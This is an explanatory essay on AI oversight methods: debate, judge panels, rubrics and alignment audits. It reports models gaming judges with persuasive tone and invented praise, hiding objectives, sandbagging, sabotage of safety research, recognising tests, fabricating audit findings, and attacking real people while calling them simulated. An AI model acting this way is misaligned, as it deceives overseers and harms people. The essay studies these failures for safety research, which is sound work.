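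This last result raises doubts about whether the critic has to learn. Arcadia Alignment got most of the benefit from a critic that was only given instructions. In early DeepMind experiments by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic did no better than having none, and they concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver. The two findings may be compatible, because selection can only choose among arguments that the model already writes fairly often, and it works on one problem at a time. Training can make a rare trick common across all problems, and over many rounds a solver could learn to beat a critic that never changes. But the DeepMind experiments were preliminary, and Arcadia Alignment's sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critiques. Its judge also had to give a verdict without reasoning first, so it may have missed good critiques.

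### What mathematics cannot show

All of the problems in the DeepMind experiment had a single correct answer that the researchers could check. Many of the tasks for which developers most want a judge, such as summarising a long document or deciding between two research plans, have no such answer. A judge who doubts a critic's algebra can redo the calculation, but has no similar way to check a claim that a summary gives too much weight to a minor point. In such cases, a confident tone may influence the judge more.

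Using mathematics problems may also have made debate look worse. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. Finding a flaw didn't always settle the question, so the judge sometimes had to solve the whole problem. This removes much of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that a judge can settle a large question by checking one small disputed claim.

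The solver and the judge also came from the same family of models and probably shared many habits. A human judge would have different weaknesses, and so might a model supervising a far more capable one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate but had mixed effects on weaker AI judges, so results with one kind of judge may not hold for the other.

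Kenton and colleagues plan to try debate on tasks without clear answers, and suggest using a stronger model's verdicts in place of the truth when measuring the results. This would show whether a weak judge's verdicts diverge from a strong one's during training, but it would miss mistakes that both judges make. A solver trained against the weak judge could learn to exploit those shared mistakes without any visible change in the results.

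## Judges' systematic errors and the use of panels

Adding a critic is one way to protect a judge whose mistakes a party has learned to exploit. Another is to change the judging, by using several judges or by giving judges a set procedure. How much this helps depends on the kind of mistakes the judges make.

### Mistakes a party can use

Suppose a judge approves 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and her mistakes depend only on how well she slept. A party can't influence her sleep, so it can raise its approval rate only by being right more often. Over many cases her mistakes average out, and she approves right answers at a rate 40 percentage points higher than wrong ones.

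Now suppose that technical language also makes her 20 points more likely to approve an answer, whether it is right or wrong.

| Answers approved | Plain language | Technical language |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong answers | 30% | 50% |

Suppose a party gains 40 points with a judge by being right and 20 by sounding technical. On a question it can't answer, it can still get the 20. The judge's error of rewarding technical language doesn't average out over many cases, because the party chooses when to exploit it.

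A small bias is hard to discover from a few cases. If a building firm used technical language in 50 disputes and plain language in another 50, the two success rates would typically differ by about 10 percentage points by chance alone, enough to hide a 9-point advantage. With 20,000 verdicts on each style, the chance difference would be only about half a point. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to use biases that no human litigant would notice.

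Professional judges have biases too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, lists experiments in which jurors and magistrates gave too much weight to the first number they heard, neglected base rates, or let hindsight affect their decisions. People also tend to accept plausible arguments that fit what they already believe, which is why Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with opposing views about COVID-19.

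### Rhetoric in detective debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can change human verdicts in AI debates, using four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom the story's readers had found most suspicious. Each side described the scene, made its case and gave a rebuttal, and neither could invent facts. The judges had not read the story.

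The researchers then rewrote one side's case and rebuttal to use one of four devices: 

- anchoring, which relies on the pull of information the judge has already heard;
- logical fallacies, such as offering a false choice between two explanations;
- professional-sounding jargon;
- greater length.

They applied each device to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others. Including unaltered versions for comparison, there were 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit.

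On average, a device moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

| Device | Estimated shift towards the side using it |
|---|---|
| Greater length | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points |
| Jargon | 7.2 points |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points |

None of the four shifts was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily have arisen by chance. The figure for length is also hard to interpret because the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, which a careful judge might have been right to count.

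The size of the overall effect is also uncertain because of how the debates were produced. Liu and colleagues tested every altered debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the device and none moved away. They rewrote the debates that failed. Rhetoric that hadn't been screened this way would probably have moved people less. But the researchers also told the debaters which devices to use, and a model trained on human verdicts might discover more effective ones.

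The opponents also had no chance to respond to the rhetoric. The researchers altered one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so nobody pointed out a fallacy or translated the jargon. The experiment therefore shows that people don't fully resist these devices on their own. It is much weaker evidence on whether a debate protects them, because the opponent is supposed to provide that protection.

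The experiment also did not include debates in which both sides used the same device. If two debaters are equally good at rhetoric, their effects on the judge might cancel out. The harm would then come mainly from debates where the side in the wrong had learned more tricks. That could happen often, since a party with a good case needs tricks less.

When asked after the verdict, about 30% of participants identified which side had used a rhetorical device. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, while the other participants had chosen it 63% of the time. Noticing the device may have made them more sceptical. But because the researchers asked only after the verdict, the cause may run the other way, with people finding it easier to see tricks in a speech they have already rejected.

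### Speaking order

Judges in the same experiment were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second. The difference looks much larger than the effect of rhetoric, but it may not come from speaking order, which Liu and colleagues kept fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The two stories where that side spoke first may have been easier, and four stories are too few to tell.

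Other research has found a bias towards the second speaker, so going first may not always help. The person running a debate controls the order and can cancel its effect, without knowing its direction, by having half the judges read the debate in one order and half in the other. Rhetoric is harder to deal with because the parties control it, and they may be using a device that nobody else has noticed.

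### Debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether judges could overcome their own mistaken beliefs. They collected pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic airliners and images of black holes. Across five experiments, 507 people chose the statement they believed, heard arguments from Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers also ran the debates with AI judges.

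| Correct answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who heard a debate improved by a statistically significant amount, but it is less clear that debate was better than consultancy. The debate group happened to start below chance, which left it more room to improve, and it finished only 9 points ahead. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and a 9-point gap between groups that small can easily be luck.

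On all ten subjects, the true position was also the one more favourable to scientific progress. For example, one true position was that scientists had captured an image of a black hole, and the false one was that this was impossible. If the debates made people readier to believe in scientific advances generally, that would have counted as better judgment.

Among the AI judges in the table, the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were significant, but the loss for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. Carro and colleagues suspect that the stronger models' training data already contained most of these facts, so a debate could give them little new information, but a persuasive case for the false statement could still mislead them.

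### When a majority is better than one judge

If one judge makes mistakes, an obvious response is to ask several and go with the majority. If each of seven judges is right with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least four are right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(7, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, for k from 4 to 7.

Here C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. With p at 65%, the majority is right about 80% of the time. If a party finds a tactic that cuts every judge's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only about 39% of the time, less often than a single judge would be.

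| Number of independent judges | Each right 65% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 45% |
| 3 | 72% | 43% |
| 7 | 80% | 39% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 16% |

The 18th-century mathematician Condorcet first worked out this result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) points out that a large panel is almost always right if each judge is right slightly more than half the time, but almost always wrong if each is right slightly less than half the time.

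With these figures, a panel of seven judges still does better than a single judge until parties use the device in about 72% of cases. An evaluation done before parties had learned the device would therefore favour a panel, perhaps strongly, but the panel's advantage would shrink as more parties used the device and eventually reverse.

A panel can also give its better judges more influence. For independent judges, the most accurate method gives each a weight of

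log(p / (1 − p)).

Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of five experts who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 82% of the time. The best weights for their votes are about 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.85 and 2.2, so the best expert outvotes the other four together and the panel is right 90% of the time. A judge who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, which counts her vote for the opposite side. But setting the weights requires knowing how accurate each judge is, and these figures will be out of date once a party has found a judge's weakness.

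### How independent real judges are

The arithmetic also assumes that judges make their mistakes independently, but some questions are hard for everybody. The correlation between judges' mistakes is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the judges are always right or wrong together. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated this correlation for panels made of repeated copies of one AI model, and found values of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A standard formula that allowed for the correlation predicted the panels' accuracy to within 2 points.

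The same formula gives these results for seven judges who are each right 65% of the time:

| Correlation between their mistakes | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 74.5% |
| 0.3 | 69.2% |
| 0.7 | 65.5% |
| 0.95 | 65.0% |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.7, adding six judges raises accuracy by half a percentage point. Using models from different families did not make their errors independent, at least when all the judges received the same instructions.

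Other tests of AI panels have also been disappointing. *SLMJury* (2026) built all ten possible three-judge panels from five small models. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, which cost a third as much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at questions that a specialised judging model called Jev had got wrong with high confidence. Every judge gave a verdict on 83 of these questions, and a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev on 82 of them. Some of those may be mistakes in the answer key, since four models agreed against it. But if most are the models' mistakes, an argument that misled Jev would probably have misled the panel too.

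### Voting and discussion

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argued that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, their theoretical work shows that systematic errors by judges can let dishonest debaters win. They also expected a majority vote to preserve any error that most of the jury shares.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel, forming the human panels by regrouping verdicts that participants had already given. With a simple majority vote, these panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest for human judges in the study.

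The debates produced most of that rise. Individual judges in the same data were already right about 61% of the time after the debates, so weighted voting added roughly 4 points. Its advantage over a simple majority is even less certain, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of 72 panels, in which weighted voting was right 47 times and simple voting 45 times.

Judges' confidence did help predict whether they were right. About 28% of judges were at least 85% confident after the debate, and 75% of those judges were right. A supervisor could accept their verdicts and send the rest for further checks, but a party that knew this would have a reason to make judges feel certain. If a panel used the weights from the previous formula and trusted each judge's stated confidence, one judge who said 95% would outvote seven who said 60%, so the party would need to fool only one judge thoroughly.

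Discussion did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. When groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after a debate, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models and gained about 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

For the AI panels, the researchers instructed some judges to start from a true general belief about the subject and others from a false one. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 then discussed each debate. When they had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where two of the three judges had started from the true belief. Accuracy on those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, while a simple vote without discussion would have kept it at 92.6%.

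Judges in the minority changed their answers more often than judges in the majority. The rates were 25.1% and 8.2% when the panel did not have to reach a consensus, and 53.8% and 5.1% when it did. In panels of identical models, minority judges who started with the correct answer abandoned it more often than those who started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one. In panels of different models, the reverse was true.

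A panel's diversity seemed to matter more than its size. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven different judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but not that of seven copies of the same model. Increasing the panel from three to seven judges made no significant difference under any method. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in the diverse panels different personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the models or the backgrounds helped. They did not try voting without discussion in diverse panels, which these results suggest would be the most promising combination.

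Panels also take more of supervisors' time. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists biased judgment and limited attention as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. Having seven people judge every answer may reduce bias, but they can then check only a seventh as many answers as they could working separately.

### Checklists and rubrics

A cheaper approach is to change how each judge decides. The legal scholars Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the judge Andrew Wistrich studied trial judges' reliance on quick intuition in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007). According to Liu and colleagues, the three proposed checklists and other ways of making judges consider several factors deliberately. In the dispute about the cracked wall, a checklist might require the judge to write down the depth of the foundations, the date of the trench and the evidence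 for each before deciding who should pay.

Liu and colleagues report that measures like these have made different judges' decisions more consistent. This helps fairness, but judges can also be consistent because they all make the same mistake. A checklist could even make a panel less accurate while making each of its members more accurate. Suppose seven judges are each right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, so that the majority is right about 80% of the time. If a checklist raises each judge's accuracy to 70% but also raises the correlation between their mistakes to 0.3, because they now all look at the same things, the majority would be right about 75% of the time.

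AI developers give their judges similar instructions, often called rubrics. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge who saw only solutions was told to be objective and ignore persuasive language, which a judge who could reliably recognise such language would hardly need to be told. The solver still learned to win with an authoritative tone and imaginary praise.

Under a more specific rule in the same rubric, the judge had to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it, because the solver might have invented the result. A judge can follow this rule without noticing that anyone is trying to persuade it. But the judge still had to decide which results were advanced, so a solver could gain by making an invented theorem sound familiar.

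Liu and colleagues suggest that human judges of AI debates answer questions about the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before giving a verdict, but they have not tested this. In their experiment, which used detective stories, participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But the solution to a detective story often depends on a physical clue, and the participants who noticed it may have been better at solving such stories. Debaters who knew about these questions would also learn to fill their speeches with physical details, relevant or not.

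### Debates that allow for some wrong verdicts

Voting and checklists both aim to reduce the number of mistakes judges make. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued that a low average error rate isn't enough, because debaters help choose which questions the judge has to answer. A panel that is right about 99% of 10,000 possible questions is wrong about 100 of them. If a dishonest debater can steer the argument to one of those 100, the panel's accuracy on the others doesn't help.

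Researchers at UK AISI have sketched a debate that allows for a judge's systematic errors. They assume that the human judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Before the argument starts, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a share ε of all questions, and he may replace the judge's answer to any marked question with any answer he likes. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any pattern of mistakes of that size.

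Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a claim is true if at least 50 of 99 papers support it, and that the judge decides whether each one does. If ε is 10% of these decisions, Bob can overturn nine. Alice can still win if 66 papers support her claim, since 57 remain, but if only 55 do, 46 remain and she loses even though her claim is true.

A rule covering every possible question would be too long to write down. The researchers therefore suggest using a frozen copy of Bob as the rule, much as the OpenAI team let debaters question earlier copies of their opponents. Someone would reset the copy before asking it about each question, and could test it on a random sample of questions to check that it stayed within its allowance. The difficulty is that the copy would have to work out in advance where the judge might go wrong.

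The share ε also depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could lead them to questions that almost never come up elsewhere, where they might be wrong nearly every time. Measuring ε on the questions that debates produce would avoid this problem, but then nobody could assume that ε is small.

Bob's allowance can also be too generous. All the questions about one cracked wall together make up a tiny fraction of the questions that people answer. If Bob knows what the dispute is about before he chooses his rule, he can mark every question about the wall, and Alice can't prove anything.

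Someone has to choose ε without knowing the right answers. On some questions, a team of experts with plenty of time could check a sample of the judge's decisions and estimate how often they were wrong. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until debates stopped producing useful answers and then lower it slightly. That would give the most protection possible while keeping debates useful, but if human judges were wrong more often than ε, some false claims would still win.

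## Investigating an AI system instead of hearing two sides

Panels, checklists and critics all leave the judge dependent on what the debaters choose to say. A developer with doubts about a model can also examine it directly. Because the model is a program, the developer can question it as often as necessary, put it in invented situations, search its training data and look at its internal calculations. AI researchers call this an audit. It is the closest AI equivalent of an inquisitorial procedure, with the auditor as the investigator and the model, usually called the target, as the suspect.

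### The case against an AI magistrate

Michael and colleagues considered the inquisitorial alternative when they made their case for debate. They list some common complaints about adversarial trials: the more skilful advocate may win, American prosecutors have more resources than the defence, lawyers surprise each other with withheld evidence, and trials cost so much that defendants accept plea bargains against their interests. A neutral magistrate who runs the investigation is supposed to avoid these problems.

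They think AI changes the comparison between adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. Two copies of one model can argue the two sides, which removes the difference in skill, and long debates between programs are much easier to run than long trials. Training is still the obstacle to an AI magistrate, because nobody knows how to reward a model directly for seeking the truth when nobody can check the answers, and a developer who could do that would have little need for debate.

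The argument works best against a magistrate that is as capable as the model under suspicion, investigates alone and announces a conclusion that people must take on trust. It is weaker against more modest investigators. A debate also needs a judge who aims at the truth, and Michael and colleagues suggest training one on human verdicts. A developer that trusts a weaker model to judge debates can also trust it to investigate. The weaker model may still lack the ability to investigate well, since it might not think of a question an opposing debater would have raised.

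A person with good tools could also investigate, or a program could gather facts that others can check and leave the decision to somebody else. If the program reports that a model recommends a particular building firm whenever a user mentions a crack, anyone can check by sending the model the same messages. The program could still omit facts, so this arrangement protects better against false accusations than against missed faults.

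An investigator may not need much intelligence when people know what kinds of fault to look for. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test on 24 medical prediction models, each with one planted flaw. A language model that could only query the models found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a plain script found all 24 flaws. A script has no incentives to worry about, but this one relied partly on a list of established medical factors, and no such list covers everything that could be wrong with a language model.

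Whoever does the checking may also report false findings. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a language model searched documents for absurd phrases that researchers had planted. When given large batches, it made up a "telepathic squirrel" and a "flying pancake" and reported them as fluently as it would a correct finding. Opening the documents would have exposed the fabrication at once, but someone who read only the report would have had no reason to doubt it.

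### What an auditor can look at

In the simplest audit, the auditor interviews the target, asking about its aims, varying the instructions and following up on odd answers. Auditors can also have the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), one target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. It did not disclose this when asked. But when it wrote users' messages, the users it made up worked at Anthropic, so the auditor tried different employers and discovered the favouritism. Auditors with a tool for generating such messages in bulk succeeded in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the target, while those without it rarely did.

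Other faults appear only when the target has a task to do. Anthropic's *Petri* is a free auditing program in which one AI model plays the users and computer systems around the target. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, extended it to test whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. They varied the purpose and method of the research, whether the target was itself the model under study, and whether it worked alone. Changing one of these at a time shows which affects the target's behaviour. They found no sabotage, although two of the models often openly refused to help. An AI grader flagged some cases, but every flag that people reviewed was mistaken.

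Training data can show where a behaviour came from, and searching it by meaning can find relevant documents even if the auditor doesn't know their wording. The auditor can also examine the target's internal activity, the numbers it calculates between reading a message and answering it. Some tools break these numbers down into patterns that a person can name. In AuditBench, one target was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Auditors limited to chat identified this in 1 of 16 runs, while those with such a tool identified it in 8.

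It is less clear that internal evidence adds much to what the target writes. Two tools that only drew more varied text from the same target succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how a model would respond to changes in its instructions. Agents with tools for reading internal activity did no better than agents that just read the transcript.

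### Searching for a planted fault

When an audit finds nothing, the AI system may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. To tell these apart, researchers run auditing games in which one team plants a fault and another looks for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored it and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

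A later game went much worse for the investigators. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which were hiding some of their ability in tests. After 160 hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. The team missed one of the two and wrongly flagged all three models that were not hiding anything, some of which showed harmless but suspicious behaviour. Guessing would have got two or three right on average.

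The team then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example brought out the full ability of both models that had been hiding it, but it also improved some of the others, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. These errors may not matter to a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the developer can measure the model's full ability without deciding whether it was hiding anything.

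Investigators do better when the target isn't trying to hide. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They had trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage, and added two harmless models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who had two hours to review the results correctly identified all five.

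The automated auditor's scores and overall report pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor almost always recorded the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left this evidence about the other two out of its report. All five models behaved oddly in many transcripts, which probably obscured the worst cases. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In this case, the auditor had trouble drawing a conclusion from a large file, a problem an investigating judge would recognise.

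### How often automated auditors succeed

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but programs can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often they succeed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single automated investigator succeeded 13% of the time in finding the hidden objective of the model that Marks and colleagues had used. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, as investigating judges can.

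Combining the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%. If investigators succeeded independently and someone could always recognise the right answer among their findings, four would reach 43%. Either the investigators tended to make the same mistakes, or the step that combined their findings discarded some correct ones. Searching the training data and reading internal activity were both important here, in contrast to the results of Karvonen and colleagues. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop its investigator, so the result may be better than it would be on an unfamiliar model.

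Anthropic tested two other automated auditors on models with planted faults. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers specified, and 88% of its attempts distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations looking for anything worrying and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many transcripts it picked out.

AuditBench is a broader test, with 14 behaviours planted in 56 models. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so this also tests a less capable investigator, a case that the argument about magistrates leaves out. The auditor made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

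| What the auditor had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that adjusts the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that drew many text continuations from the target (the best tool) | 58.0% |

Even the best figure overstates the success, because a developer would have ten suspicions to investigate, most of them wrong. Some tools did more harm than good. Auditors who read the Petri summaries asked the target about a third as many questions and often pursued whatever the summaries suggested. Targets pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, much as the truthful witnesses gave up correct answers under cross-examination.

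Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of targets and 22.2% on the hardest, which the researchers had trained more strongly not to confess. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. These figures give some idea of how an audit's accuracy falls once the target has adapted to it.

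Some auditors may have failed because there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only 7 of 13 AuditBench models clearly showed their supposed behaviour, under criteria fixed in advance. A new auditing method worked on all seven. But the 13 models seem to have been the smaller versions of the targets, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The success rates above come from versions built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that every Llama target showed its behaviour more often than the original model did.

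Planted faults also partly answer the argument about the magistrate. Researchers know where the fault is, so they can reward an investigator for finding it without relying on anyone's verdict. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train investigators to find prompts that trigger specified harmful behaviours. It is uncertain whether investigators trained this way would also be good at finding faults that nobody planted.

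### When the target recognises the test

A model that recognises a test can behave better than it would with real users. Evaluators often count how many times the model mentions, in its reasoning or its answers, that it may be in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) quotes the first two figures below, and the others come from Souly and colleagues.

| Evaluator | Model | How often it mentioned a possible test |
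|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to a third of runs in some tests |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rose from 20% to 80% during training |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5%, or 36.3% with reasoning |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, before release | 12.7%, or 17.1% with reasoning |

Only the last two rows can be compared with each other, because the evaluators used different tests. All the figures probably understate how often models recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few mentions of being tested in its own tests and warned that models may recognise a test without revealing it.

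Asking the model directly gives a higher estimate. *EvalDetectBench* showed 12 models a mix of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 89% of the time. For each of the three developers with several generations of models in the study, the newest model scored highest.

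Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would, and another in which recognising a test and acting on it were separate abilities. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That seems reasonable, since good behaviour would have shown little, although bad behaviour would still have been informative.

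Running more tests helps only if the target sometimes takes one for real use. If it fails to recognise a share m of the tests, and each test is independent, the chance that at least one of n tests goes unrecognised is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If m is 1%, 300 independent tests give a 95% chance of at least one revealing transcript. But tests from the same program share features, so a target that recognises one may recognise nearly all. The auditor also has to notice the revealing transcript, which the automated auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment often failed to do.

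Making tests more realistic is a more direct remedy. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and working conditions of a real coding assistant. On ordinary tasks, the best of their models could tell the imitation from real use only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to recognise as tests, partly because an opportunity to sabotage safety research is unusual. They point out that a real opportunity would look just as unusual. A model that suspects a test in both cases may behave the same way in both, in which case the test is still informative.

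### A model that took real people for part of a test

An incident in July 2026 showed that the opposite mistake can be dangerous. During a cybersecurity evaluation by UK AISI, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise, and wrote that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in a closed simulation. They changed what the model had apparently learned beforehand by adding as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue in some replays, and stopped and questioned it in others.

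With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. When it simply continued the task, it attacked in every observed replay, even with all 16 additions. With an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

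An auditor who relied on interviews would have heard the right answer from these models and missed what they did. The finding is limited because the replays were simulations, and some models may have suspected this. The researchers think one newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, may have done better partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

### What an opponent would add

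A debate between two of these models about whether the attack was acceptable might well have ended with the correct verdict, but it wouldn't have shown how either model behaves in the middle of a long task. An auditor can find that out because the evidence doesn't have to come from one of the parties. The auditor can also change one fact and rerun the episode, which a court can't do with a builder.

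However, an audit mostly examines how a model tends to behave, while a debate mostly tests whether a particular answer is right. A model with no hidden aims can still be wrong about why a wall cracked, and an opponent may know the real cause. But an audit can also reveal that a judge is being fooled. Anyone who read a few dozen of the later solutions that Kenton and colleagues' model wrote without a critic would have noticed the imaginary judges, even if they couldn't solve the problems themselves.

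The auditor has no opponent who gains by finding what the audit missed. After Treutlein and colleagues' game, for example, the researchers reported further incriminating evidence that the auditor had not found. A developer could create some opposition by paying a second auditor, or rewarding a second program, only for serious and verifiable faults that the first one overlooked. The second auditor would then have a reason to question the first one's favourite theory, but also to exaggerate minor faults, so someone would have to decide which faults were serious.

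Developers can also make an audit less reliable by training against it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes AI agents that try to correct a model's faults through further training, and cautions that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment. If a developer keeps the version of a model that scores best on Petri, it may be selecting partly for better behaviour and partly for misbehaviour that Petri doesn't catch. To tell the difference, the developer would need a second audit that wasn't used to choose the model.
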